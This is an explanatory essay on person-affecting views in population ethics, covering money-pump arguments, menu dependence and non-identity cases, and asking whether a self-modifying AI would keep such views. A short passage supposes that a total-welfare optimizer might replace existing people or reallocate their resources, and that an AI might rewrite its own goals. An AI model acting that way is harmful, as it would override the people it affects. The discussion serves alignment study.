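# Person-affecting views in a coherent, self-modifying AI

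## Person-affecting views and what it means for an AI to be coherent

Person-affecting views are positions in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many people there will be. They share the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, so adding a happy person to the world is not in itself an improvement. Their main rival is the total view, an impersonal view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, whoever enjoys it. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person living it, and a life with welfare below zero is not worth living.

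Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, describes an agent that ranks everything it might bring about on one consistent scale. Many person-affecting views fit such a scale badly, because some rank outcomes in a cycle and others rank the same outcomes differently depending on which options are available. People can hold such views for a lifetime without much trouble, but an AI that can inspect and rewrite its own goals might replace them, and the people alive at the time would have a stake in the replacement.

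### Where the views come from

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, was answering the common objection that utilitarians must have as many children as possible, provided the children would be happy. He replied that every duty exists for someone's sake, and that the birth of a happy child, side effects aside, makes nobody happier. The parents and neighbours are as happy as before, and the child has no earlier state to compare with. Narveson imagined a king who promises the citizens of Fervia a rise in their general happiness, then annexes a city of very happy Martians. The average rises, but no Fervian gains anything. He also compared having children to making promises: we ought to keep our promises, but nobody concludes that we must make as many as we can. Six years later he summarized his view in a sentence that Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes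 as a statement of our most common intuition: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Long after he had given up utilitarianism, Narveson still held that parents do not confer life on anyone, since there is no one to confer it on before birth.

Two claims are at work in this argument, and Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, separates them. The person-affecting restriction is the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some person. Existence anticomparativism is the claim that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. The usual defence of anticomparativism runs like this: if existing were better for Alice, then never existing would be worse for her, and in that case there would be no Alice for it to be worse for. (Some philosophers dispute the inference.)

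Without the second claim, the restriction is compatible with total utilitarianism, because if existence can benefit a person, each happy life is better for the one who lives it. Together, the two claims imply that creating Alice improves nothing. Unfortunately, the same reasoning suggests that creating a person whose life would be agony makes nothing worse, since never existing would not have been better for her. Many defenders therefore adopt an asymmetry, on which miserable extra lives count against an outcome but happy ones do not count for it. Narveson also argued for this asymmetry, on the grounds that parents of a suffering child have failed that child, whereas parents who never conceive a happy child have failed no one.

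Part of the appeal of person-affecting views comes from particular cases. A couple could have a child whose life would be good, but they stay childless because they expect to be better off that way. As Broome observes, few people think the couple act wrongly, and few think the child's good life was even a reason to have the child. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they routinely count the people saved but not their descendants, whose total welfare will be much larger. The total view also has implications that are hard to accept. Thornley describes a donor with $4,500, enough to save a child from malaria and so add about 70 years of good life. The same money might instead reduce the chance of human extinction this century by one in ten quadrillion. If a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years lie ahead, that reduction is worth 700 years in expectation, and the total view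 favours it over saving the child. It is natural to object that the child exists and those other people need never exist, and this objection is a person-affecting one.

Not everyone finds person-affecting views appealing. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Narveson was partly answering, preferred a universe with two million happy beings to a universe with one million equally happy beings, and said he would not know how to argue with somebody who disagreed. Thornley thinks the advantages of person-affecting views are largely illusory.

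"Neutral" is also ambiguous. As a rule of conduct, neutrality says that, other things equal, we may create a person with a good life but need not. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, by Thornley, defines person-affecting views by this rule. Broome treats neutrality as a claim about value, that a world with the extra person is neither better nor worse than the same world without her. A parent can follow the rule without ranking outcomes, but an agent that acts on a ranking must place the world with the extra person somewhere in it. One way is to set a critical level, the welfare level above which adding a person makes an outcome better. On the total view, the critical level is zero. The intuition Broome describes doesn't set a single level, since most people are neutral about a range of possible lives.

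### One choice, several verdicts

Suppose an agent can create no one, create Alice with a slightly happy life (welfare 10), or create her with a very happy life (welfare 100). Everyone else fares the same in all three cases. On the total view, creating Alice with the very happy life is best and creating no one is worst. Person-affecting views differ on whether and when Alice counts.

Presentism is the view that only people who exist at the time of choice count. Alice does not exist yet, so her welfare does not count until she is born, after which it counts as much as anyone's. Fixed-date presentism is the view that only people who existed at one set date count, no matter when the agent makes the choice. If that date falls before Alice's birth, her welfare still does not count when she is forty.

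Necessitarianism is the view that only people who will exist whatever the agent chooses count morally. Alice is not one of these people if the agent can choose to create no one, but she becomes one if that option is removed.

Actualism counts only people who do or will actually exist, and who these people are can depend on the choice itself. If the agent creates no one, there is no Alice whose interests it has neglected. If it creates Alice with a slightly happy life, her interests count, and she could have had a much better life. Actualists disagree over how to state this as a rule. The table below uses the version that judges each option by the interests of the people who would exist if the agent chose it.

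The harm-minimization view is the view that we should minimize the total shortfall between each person's welfare and the most they could have had. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, gives it an exact form. A person's peak is the highest welfare she has in any available outcome, and the harm of an outcome *W* is

harm(*W*) = Σ (peak − welfare in *W*), summed over the people who exist in *W*.

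Alice's peak welfare is 100. Creating her slightly happy does 90 units of harm, and creating her very happy does none. Creating no one also does none, because the sum counts only harms to people who exist in the outcome. Meacham treats non-existence as welfare 0 when finding the peak, so creating someone with a life at −5 does 5 units of harm, which is how the view accounts for the asymmetry about miserable lives.

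| View | All three options | No one, or slightly happy Alice | Slightly happy or very happy Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Very happy Alice | Slightly happy Alice | Very happy Alice |
| Presentism, either kind, before Alice is born | Any | Either | Either |
| Necessitarianism | Any | Either | Very happy Alice |
| Actualism | No one or very happy Alice | Either | Very happy Alice |
| Harm minimization | No one or very happy Alice | Either | Very happy Alice |

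All this assumes that the slightly happy person and the very happy person are both Alice, but often they would be different people. Meacham discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which a girl has a child at 14 and gives it a hard life that is still worth living. If she had waited until 21, she would have had a different child with a much better life. When someone must create one of two different people, narrow views permit creating the worse-off one, while wide views require creating the better-off one. Meacham reaches the wide verdict by treating the two possible children as counterparts, stand-ins for one another across outcomes, so that the early child's welfare is compared with the later child's and falls short. As Thornley notes, this verdict fits poorly with the restriction, since waiting is obligatory although it is better for nobody in particular.

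### The axioms

A coherent agent is one whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) applies these axioms to preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An option with only one possible outcome also counts as a lottery.

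*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or holds them equally good. This is easy with two investment portfolios, but it is less obvious that a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor holds them equally good.

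Transitivity requires that if a holiday in Bangkok is at least as good as one in Amsterdam, and one in Cardiff is at least as good as one in Bangkok, then one in Cardiff is at least as good as one in Amsterdam. The standard argument for this axiom is that an agent who violates it is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain.

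*Independence.* A part that two lotteries share should make no difference to which one the agent prefers. People often violate this axiom. Many prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each. This is the Allais paradox, and whether it discredits the people or the axiom is still in dispute.

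*Continuity* requires that if one outcome is worst, another best and a third in between, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in between. The agent will therefore accept a small enough chance of any bad outcome in exchange for a gain. People do this when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, since crossing carries a small risk of death.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* that assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ *p* · *u*(outcome). The preferences determine these numbers once we choose a zero and a unit. For example, if Amsterdam is 0, Cardiff is 1, and the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff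 and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is 0.75.

Utility in this sense is different from welfare, because the theorem doesn't restrict what utility measures and doesn't require it to measure anyone's good. An agent could set *u* equal to the total welfare of everyone alive on one particular day, ignore everyone born later, and still satisfy every axiom.

A further condition with a confusingly similar name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, applies to choices from menus. It requires that if an agent picks an option from a large menu, and the menu shrinks but still contains that option, the agent picks it again. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. Menu dependence is the failure of this condition, in which the ranking or permissibility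 of two options changes when a third is added or removed.

Under three of the views in the table, whether the agent may create slightly happy Alice depends on which other options are available. Under harm minimization and actualism, it may do so if the only alternative is creating no one, but not if it could also create very happy Alice. Under necessitarianism, it may do so if all three options are available, but not if "no one" is removed. Harm minimization and necessitarianism still give a complete and transitive ranking within any single menu, so their problem appears only across menus. An agent with one fixed utility function never has this problem, because removing lower-utility options doesn't change which option has the highest utility.

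Whether menu dependence is irrational is a separate question. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can judge whether a pattern of choices is consistent without considering something outside it, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. For example, a modest guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take a given slice only when a larger one is available, and her choices are not confused. The common reply is to redescribe the options so that "this slice" and "this slice, the largest" count as different options.

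### Why the question arises for AI

An optimizer that maximizes total welfare gives no special weight to existing people. If it could produce more welfare by giving their resources to other beings, it would have reason to replace them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers the possibility that some minds running on computers could be real versions of Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", creatures that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Large numbers of digital minds could have the same effect as large individual gains. A person-affecting restriction looks like a safeguard because, if the welfare of beings who do not yet exist gives no reason to create them, the optimizer gains nothing by clearing space for them.

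It is less clear how much protection that provides. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines AI policy from a person-affecting perspective, considering only the interests of existing people. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years if it went well. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. The inputs are speculative, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on these exact numbers, because someone who also counted future generations would have far more to lose from extinction.

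Suppose designers built the restriction into an AI that can modify itself. The restriction is reflectively stable if the AI would keep it. Whether it would depends on what the AI wants when it considers the change, and on whether anything pushes it toward coherence at all. Philosophical arguments that the restriction is false do not settle the question, because the AI might reject a sound argument or accept a bad one.

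If the restriction did change, it might not become the total view, because the axioms alone allow many alternatives. An agent might count only the people alive on some fixed date, or it might count everyone but adopt a critical level so high that it never had reason to create Alice, even at 100.

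## Cyclic preferences and the trades that exploit them

An agent that acts on a ranking must rank the world with Alice above, below or equal to the world without her. If creating her makes things neither better nor worse, the natural choice is to rank the two worlds equally. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about how to rank populations, Greaves calls this the principle of equal existence, under which two worlds are equally good if they differ only in that one contains an extra person.

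### Why neutrality cannot be a tie

The principle has a problem when the same person could be added at two different levels of welfare. Suppose again that Alice could have a slightly happy life (welfare 10) or a very happy one (welfare 100). By the principle, the world with slightly happy Alice is as good as the world without her, and so is the world with very happy Alice. Since "equally good" is a transitive relation, the two worlds with Alice must be equally good. But the world with very happy Alice seems better, because it contains the same people, Alice is far better off, and nobody is worse off.

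Broome, from whom Greaves takes the argument, concludes that in any given situation there can be at most one level of welfare at which adding a person leaves the value of the world unchanged. Adding someone above this critical level is good, and adding someone below it is bad. The level may vary with the size and welfare of the existing population. This is much less neutrality than people want, since they consider adding a person neutral for a wide range of lives.

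One response is that "neither better nor worse" does not have to mean "equally good", because the two worlds could be unranked. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that neutrality is defensible if interpreted correctly. Necessitarians can instead accept that all three worlds are equally good, but only while "no one" is an option.

The argument needs the same Alice in both worlds. A couple with one frozen embryo can face such a case, because they can decide whether to implant it and also whether to save for the education of the child it would become. This example answers another possible objection, that by the time there is a particular person to benefit, her existence is perhaps no longer up to us.

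### Shah's three trades

Rohin Shah's *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (2022) builds a series of trades from the same judgments to argue against Narveson's slogan about making people happy. The agent starts with a future in which Alice will never exist, and an exploiter offers three successive changes to that future.

| Trade | Why the agent accepts | Balance |
|---|---|---|
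| Receive $0.01 to switch from no Alice to slightly happy Alice | Creating her is neutral, so the cent decides | +$0.01 |
| Pay $1.00 to switch from slightly happy to very happy Alice | She will exist either way, and it is good to make her happier | −$0.99 |
| Receive $0.01 to switch from very happy Alice to no Alice | Her existence is neutral, so the cent decides | −$0.98 |

The agent ends where it began, 98 cents poorer. All three trades take place before Alice exists, so the last one cancels a plan and kills nobody. The one-cent payments matter because without them the agent would be indifferent about whether Alice exists and might turn those offers down. With them, its preferences form a strict cycle: it prefers slightly happy Alice and a gain of one cent to its starting point, very happy Alice and a loss of 99 cents to that, no Alice and a loss of 98 cents to that, and its starting point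 to no Alice and a loss of 98 cents.

A more moderate view would give new people's welfare some weight, but less than that of people who will exist anyway. Shah considers a discount by a factor of ten. Suppose a very happy life for Alice is worth 2 units of value before the discount. The agent agrees to create a slightly happy Alice for free, since that is a small gain even after discounting. It then gives up 1 unit to make her very happy, because she will now exist either way and the full difference counts. Finally, it accepts 0.5 units to return to a future without her, because her existence is optional again and the discount reduces the value of her very happy life to 0.2. The agent ends up with no Alice and half a unit less than it started with.

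A milder discount only makes the loss smaller. If the two lives are worth *s* and *v* before the discount, and new people's welfare has weight *d*, the agent will pay up to *ds* to create slightly happy Alice and up to *v* − *s* to improve her life, and will give up very happy Alice for anything above *dv*. The exploiter can therefore extract almost

*ds* + (*v* − *s*) − *dv* = (1 − *d*)(*v* − *s*).

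This is positive whenever *d* is below 1. The agent is safe from these trades only if it gives new people's welfare full weight, as the total view does, or if it stops judging each pair of worlds separately.

### The same cycle with a hundred million people

With larger populations, a cycle can arise without any payments to break ties. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) compares three worlds to defend what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

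| World | Welfare of the original 1 million people | Welfare of the other 99 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | They do not exist | 100 million |
| A+ | 101 | 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 300 million |

Someone with person-affecting intuitions who compares these worlds two at a time will rank A+ over A, because the original million are each slightly better off and the newcomers, whose lives are worth living, have no complaint. They will also rank Z over A+. Both worlds contain the same hundred million people, and moving to Z takes 98 units from each of the original million, or 98 million in total, but gives 2 units to each of the others, or 198 million in total, and makes everyone equal. But they will rank A over Z, because the original million are 97 units better off in A, and on this view the good lives of 99 million people who would not otherwise exist do not make up for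 that loss.

Huemer accepts the first two rankings and concludes by transitivity that Z is better than A. He raised the original people's welfare from 100 to 101 in A+ partly to forestall the person-affecting objection, because even someone who ignores the added people must then prefer A+ to A.

A comment under Shah's post describes a related argument by Tomi Francis that doesn't rely on barely livable lives. It starts with a world of a hundred people. The first step makes them better off and adds ten billion others whose lives are happy. The second step makes the original hundred slightly worse off, returning them to where they started, and makes the ten billion much better off. Each step looks like an improvement, and the only difference between the first world and the last is the ten billion extra happy people. If betterness is transitive, adding them was good, which contradicts neutrality.

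### Which trade each view refuses

In a reply to *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, Thornley points out that the main person-affecting views in the philosophical literature all allow an agent to avoid completing Shah's trades, though they differ on where the agent can stop.

Harm minimizers refuse the first cent. Since very happy Alice will be available, creating slightly happy Alice would leave her 90 units short of her peak, whereas creating no one harms nobody. Another comment on the post gives an example that makes this refusal look reasonable. A selfish millionaire accepts $1,000 to have a child who will grow up with a lot of struggles, though he could easily provide much better. This seems bad even if the child is glad to exist, but it doesn't seem bad for a poor family to have a child with the same prospects and give it everything they can.

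Presentists and necessitarians take the first cent but refuse to pay the dollar. Alice does not exist yet, so on the presentist view the dollar buys nothing that counts. Necessitarians refuse because her existence still depends on the agent's choices, since the exploiter will later offer a future without her.

Actualists can refuse the last trade, because if they keep very happy Alice, she will actually exist and her welfare will count in favour of keeping her. This defence is weaker than the others because it permits the agent to stop but doesn't require it. If the agent takes the cent instead, Alice never exists, so no actual person has lost a good life. An actualist who judges one trade at a time could therefore complete the cycle without doing anything impermissible. The loss becomes objectionable only if the actualist compares the whole sequence with refusing every offer, because the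 sequence leaves the people who exist anyway 98 cents poorer.

The timing of the trades also matters. If the dollar offer comes after Alice's birth, the presentist will pay it because she now counts. It will then refuse the last trade, which could now only mean killing her, so it never returns to its starting point. But it has spent a net 99 cents on a result that, before she existed, it considered worse than never creating her. A presentist that foresees this should refuse the first cent to stop itself from making a choice it will later think right. Necessitarians face the same problem once Alice's existence no longer depends on them. A fixed-date presentist whose date falls before her birth avoids the problem because it never comes to care about her.

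The same views avoid cycling among Huemer's worlds if the agent chooses once from all three. Presentists and necessitarians choose A+, which is best for the original million. Harm minimizers choose A, where each of the million is one unit below their highest welfare in any of the three worlds. The total harm in A is 1 million units, compared with 98 million in Z and 198 million in A+. The version of actualism that judges each option by the people who would exist in it rejects A because A's inhabitants would do better in A+, and rejects A+ because A+'s inhabitants would do better overall in Z. It therefore chooses Z, which reduces the welfare of the original million from 100 to 3.

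Shah did not think the four families capture what most people have in mind. He described all of them except actualism to someone unfamiliar with population ethics, who found them ridiculous and preferred the simple view that his money pump exploits. One person's reaction is weak evidence, but it fits his aim of challenging a common intuition rather than the philosophical literature.

### Agents that plan ahead

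Shah's agent accepts each trade as if there would never be another. Gustafsson (2022) calls this myopic choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether such arguments can support the axioms of expected-utility theory. Exploiting a myopic agent proves little, since someone who knows which offers are coming can exploit even a reasonable person who doesn't. Gustafsson therefore assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance.

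Such an agent can use backward induction, which means predicting its choice at the last offer, using that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the start. Suppose that refusing any of Shah's offers ends the trading. At the last offer, the agent would give up very happy Alice for a cent. Paying the dollar would therefore lead to a future without Alice and a net loss of 98 cents, while refusing would leave the agent with slightly happy Alice and a gain of one cent. Because it is neutral about whether she exists, it takes the first cent, refuses to pay the dollar, and ends up a cent richer.

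Gustafsson's answer is to put the demand for payment first, in what he calls the Upfront Money Pump. Alice's case fits this design if very happy Alice is the starting point and the offers come in the following order:

1. The agent can pay 50 cents to keep very happy Alice and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses, it can switch to slightly happy Alice and gain 2 cents.
3. If it refuses again, it can switch to no Alice and gain 1 cent.
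4. If it refuses all three offers, it keeps very happy Alice for free.

At the last offer the agent would take the cent, since it is neutral about Alice's existence. At the offer before that, it would accept slightly happy Alice and 2 cents, because refusing would lead to no Alice and 1 cent. So at the start it is choosing between very happy Alice at a cost of 50 cents and slightly happy Alice with a gain of 2 cents. It would pay a dollar for that improvement in her life, so it pays the 50 cents, although it could have kept very happy Alice for nothing.

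Huemer's worlds fit the same design without any sweeteners. The agent starts with A and can pay a fee to keep it. If it refuses, it is offered Z, and if it refuses Z, it is offered A+. At the last offer it would choose A+ over A, so refusing Z would lead to A+. It prefers Z to A+, so it would accept Z, and it pays the fee to avoid that outcome. The fee could lower the welfare of each of the original million people by almost 97 units, because A would still be better for them than Z.

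The Upfront Money Pump needs a weaker assumption than an earlier version, which repeats refused offers up to a total of three. The earlier version assumes that the agent keeps trusting its future choices even after it has made an irrational one, and it is not obvious that a rational agent would. In the Upfront Money Pump, by backward induction, the agent should take the first offer, which ends the series immediately. We therefore need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as it makes no mistakes.

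The agent might adopt a rule of refusing any option that could lead to a result it would never pick from the full menu. It would never pick very happy Alice at a cost of 50 cents when it could have her for free, so under this rule it must refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the rule doesn't undermine the agent's reasoning about what comes next, because refusing still leads to slightly happy Alice, which the agent likes less. He also constructs another pump, using gambles, in which everything the agent can do leads to a result of the kind the rule forbids, so the rule cannot protect it. An agent that could commit itself to refusing every offer would escape, but whether a rational agent can stick to such a plan is a separate dispute.

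The Alice version also depends on ties that a single cent can break. Gustafsson assumes that if two options are equally good, a slightly worse version of one is worse than the other. If an agent stays neutral about Alice even when someone adds a cent to one side, it doesn't consider the two worlds equally good, and its preferences are incomplete.

Gustafsson considers a metaphysical objection to the money pump for the A, A+, Z cycle. If each person could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced them, the offers could never put the same 99 million people in both A+ and Z, because they reach those worlds through different histories. He rejects this theory of identity as dubious, partly because the corresponding theory about death, that each of us could die only in the way we will in fact die, is implausible.

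An agent with cyclic preferences may rarely meet someone who would exploit them. Gustafsson argues that a possible money pump is enough to show that the preferences are irrational, because an agent's rationality should not depend on luck in the situations it encounters. This is a reasonable standard for judging preferences, but it does not estimate how much such an agent would lose in practice, and Gustafsson does not claim that it does.

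### Could betterness itself be intransitive?

Someone could accept the cycle and give up transitivity instead. Larry Temkin is the best-known defender of this position in population ethics. Greaves explains that Temkin starts from the idea that some moral ideals are "essentially comparative", so that how well an outcome satisfies them depends on what we compare it with. In Huemer's case, what matters between A and A+ is that nobody is worse off, while what matters between A+ and Z is how a fixed population shares its welfare. If different considerations govern different pairs, there is no obvious reason why the overall ranking should be transitive.

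Gustafsson's opening example has the same structure. A professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each small difference in salary matters less to him than prestige. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because a $1,000 difference matters more to him than prestige. A dean who knows this trades him from full professor to assistant, then to associate, then back to full, charging him $20 for each trade.

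The standard reply is that nobody should have preferences that such trades can exploit. Huemer notes that some philosophers block the inference by denying that it is always rational to choose the better of two options, but he finds that none of them gives a reason for this denial that is independent of intransitivity.

Huemer also has an argument that involves no trading. Suppose there are four unrelated states of affairs, where *w* is better than *x*, *x* than *y*, *y* than *z*, and *z* than *w*. Compare having both *w* and *y* with having both *x* and *z*. The first combination should be better, because *w* is better than *x* and *y* is better than *z*. But the second should also be better, because *x* is better than *y* and *z* is better than *w*, and two things cannot each be better than the other. A defender of intransitivity could deny that we may add up comparisons in this way. This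 is harder here than in population ethics, because Huemer stipulates that the states do not affect one another's value.

An AI that optimizes faces a more immediate problem. If it has the cyclic ranking and must choose among A, A+ and Z, each option is worse than another, so it has no best option to choose. Greaves thinks that Temkin's considerations support a different conclusion at least as well, that there are several betterness rankings, one for each set of available options. Each ranking can be transitive, but the rankings conflict with one another, so how two options compare can depend on which others are available (menu dependence).

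The pump therefore exploits an agent that is indifferent to whether Alice exists, cares about her welfare whenever she exists in both of two options, and judges each pair of options the same way whatever else is available. Other views avoid the pump by dropping one of these conditions. Presentists don't count Alice's welfare until she exists. Necessitarians and harm minimizers let their judgments vary with the available options, and actualists let theirs vary with what they choose. The total view gives up neutrality about her existence. An AI built on the simple intuition could stop its losses by making any of these changes, so the pump alone would not give it a reason to adopt the total view in particular. Shah says the argument is not meant to demolish person-affecting views. Thornley, who rejects those views, agrees that the argument works against the simple intuition but thinks that ruling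 out the others takes different arguments, such as the one in Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*.

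## Verdicts that depend on the options available or on past choices

Harm minimizers and necessitarians avoid Shah's cycle because their verdict on two options can change when a third is available. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Meacham doesn't think a violation counts against a theory by itself. Our ordinary moral judgments seem to violate the condition too, so anyone who wants to use it against a theory has to argue for it first. Thornley relies on particular cases rather than on the condition.

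Suppose an agent must create either Amy, with a barely good life (welfare 1), or Bobby, with a wonderful one (welfare 100), and the choice affects nothing else. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require the agent to create Bobby. Thornley argues that narrow views run into problems when the agent has a third option, and wide views when it chooses in two steps.

### Narrow views and the extra option

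In the case that Thornley calls Expanded Non-Identity, the agent can also create both people with mediocre lives.

| Option | Amy's welfare | Bobby's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | does not exist |
| Bobby alone | does not exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view might still permit the agent to create Amy alone, with a life at 1. But creating both would raise Amy to 10 and give Bobby a good life, also at 10. Defenders of the view can point out that Bobby would then be 90 units below what he could have had. Thornley replies that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, not Amy alone, since creating only Amy means Bobby never exists. If Amy asked why she has a life at 1 when she could have had one at 10, the agent would have to answer that improving her life meant also creating someone else, whose good life could have been even better.

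Suppose instead that the view permits creating both. The agent may then lower Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 so that Amy can have a mediocre life. The total view forbids this trade, because a total of 20 is less than 100, even though critics often complain that the total view makes particular people worse off in order to create more people. A defender might say that Bobby has no complaint, since the agent could have created Amy alone and he need not have existed. Thornley thinks it still matters not to make a particular person much worse off. The trade would also be wrong if the only options were creating Bobby alone and creating both, and it is hard to see how adding the option of giving Amy an even worse life could make it right.

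The remaining possibility is that the agent must create Bobby alone. Thornley thinks this is the correct verdict, but a narrow view permits creating Amy alone when the only alternative is creating Bobby alone. Adding an impermissible option has therefore made a permissible option wrong. Thornley calls this Losers Can Dislodge Winners and compares it with an anecdote in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

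Unlike Morgenbesser, the defender of a narrow view has an explanation, which is that a life at 1 harms Amy once she could have had a life at 10. Thornley replies that the agent does nothing for Amy by creating Bobby instead, since she would have had a good life and now has none. Joe Horton calls this the problem of backfiring complaints, because a complaint on Amy's behalf makes it wrong to create her. The agent can't be acting for Bobby's sake either, since on a narrow view his wonderful life gave it no duty to create him when the only alternative was creating Amy alone. If the agent acts for nobody's sake, the view has become impersonal, which is what its supporters wanted to avoid.

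Another awkward result follows if harms count against creating someone but good lives don't count in favour. Suppose prospective parents early in a twin pregnancy can either end it or have the twins and slightly favour one, giving that twin welfare 100 and the other 99. Whichever twin they favour, the other is harmed, because that twin could have been better off. Ending the pregnancy harms neither twin, so the parents would have to end it. Splitting their attention evenly doesn't help, because they could have made either twin better off by favouring that one.

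The person-affecting views from the earlier sections give different verdicts in Expanded Non-Identity. Before Amy or Bobby exists, presentists permit all three options. So do necessitarians, because neither person exists in every option. Harm minimizers who compare each person only with herself permit only creating Bobby alone, which does no harm, while creating Amy alone does 9 units and creating both does 90. Actualists who judge each option by the people who would exist in it reach the same verdict, because Amy would be better off if the agent created both, and Bobby would be better off if the agent created only him. Meacham's own version of harm minimization, which uses counterparts, is a wide view.

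The welfare levels can also be changed. Creating Amy alone becomes harder to defend if both people would have lives at 20, and creating both becomes harder to defend if both would have lives at 2.

### Wide views and the two levers

Wide views require creating Bobby rather than Amy from the start, so adding the option of creating both doesn't change that verdict. Thornley's argument against wide views splits the choice into two decisions. The agent first decides whether to create Amy at 1 or no one, and cannot change this decision later. Then it decides whether to create Bobby at 100 or no one. Neutrality makes each decision optional when taken separately. But an agent that creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby produces the result that wide views forbid in the one-step choice.

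Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's creation. If the levers are tied together, the agent can only pull both or neither, and wide views forbid pulling both. If the levers are separate, the agent can pull one after the other.

A permissive wide view allows this when the levers are separate but not when a rope ties them together, even though the result is the same. It also loses much of the appeal of wide views. In Parfit's case, a girl could have a child now or a happier child later, and presumably she could have both. If so, her situation resembles the one with separate levers, and a permissive view lets her have only the worse-off child.

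The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested, in reply to Thornley, that the verdict may change because tying the levers together also removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley answers with a case in which the agent has four buttons, for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both or neither. All four options are available in a single choice, so Risberg's suggestion implies that the agent may create Amy alone. Someone drawn to a wide view would hardly accept this when the agent could create Bobby alone instead.

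A restrictive wide view forbids the sequence even when the levers are separate. Someone who created Amy decades ago must now create Bobby. A friend who asks for advice about having a child would have to describe all their past decisions about children. If they once declined to have a child whose life would have been even better, the view forbids them to have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

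Some wide views fall between these two. They might forbid the sequence only if the agent foresaw the second decision when it created Amy, or only if it already intended not to create Bobby. Thornley argues against all wide views, starting from the assumption that neither the rope nor past choices make a moral difference.

1. On any wide view, pulling both levers is wrong when someone has tied them together.
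2. The rope makes no difference, so pulling both is also wrong when they are separate.
3. An agent that has pulled the left lever must therefore not pull the right one.
4. Past choices make no difference, so an agent that has not pulled the left lever must not pull the right one either.
5. Not pulling the right lever means creating Bobby, so the agent must always create him.

This contradicts neutrality. A wide view can avoid it by letting the rope or past choices matter.

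The third step assumes that the second pull is the wrong one. An agent that reasons backwards might avoid the problem by refusing to create Amy in the first place, since it could later decline to create Bobby. In a revised version, Thornley also presents the problem for wide views as a trilemma. Refusing the first pull is hard to defend, because creating Amy gives her a good life and leaves the agent free to create Bobby. Refusing would be even odder if Amy's welfare were 99. Prospective parents would have to wait until they could give a child the best possible life, even if having a child earlier would not stop them from having another one then.

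The main defence of letting past choices matter comes from resolute choice, an approach to sequential decisions associated with Edward McClennen. A resolute agent adopts a permissible plan and keeps to it, even when it would have been free to choose otherwise without the plan. For example, it might plan to create both Amy and Bobby. After creating Amy, it creates Bobby because the plan requires it, although it could have declined to create him if it had never created Amy.

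Thornley accepts that past choices might matter in other cases, including money pumps, but denies that they matter here. By the second decision, Amy exists and nothing the agent does will affect her, so it cannot have a duty to her to create Bobby. A duty to create Bobby for his own sake would imply that existence is somehow good for him, and a duty to create him for nobody's sake would be impersonal. Either reason for creating him would apply equally if Amy had never existed.

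Resolute choice is easier to defend in another of Parfit's cases. A hitchhiker stranded in the desert will get a lift only if the driver can tell that he will pay when they reach town. Once there, he has no reason to pay, but he is better off being someone who keeps to a plan to pay. In the lever case, it isn't better for Amy or Bobby that the agent keeps to its plan. Still, a plan can be best by an agent's own values even when keeping to it benefits nobody in particular. This seems enough to make a resolute agent with a wide view consistent over time, but it doesn't explain why the view is person-affecting.

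### When the order of consideration matters

Not all menu dependence is equally troubling. Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, examines a condition that allows some kinds of it and rules out others. Let C(*S*) be the set of permissible options in a menu *S*. Path Independence requires that, for any menus *S* and *T*,

C(*S* ∪ *T*) = C(C(*S*) ∪ C(*T*)).

An agent can split a large menu into two smaller ones, discard the impermissible options in each, and choose from what is left. The result must be the same as if it had considered all the options at once. The order in which an agent considers its options seems morally arbitrary, and if the order affects the result, someone who controls the order can manipulate the agent.

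Path Independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions taken together:

- **Property α:** an option that is permissible in a menu remains permissible in any smaller menu that contains it.
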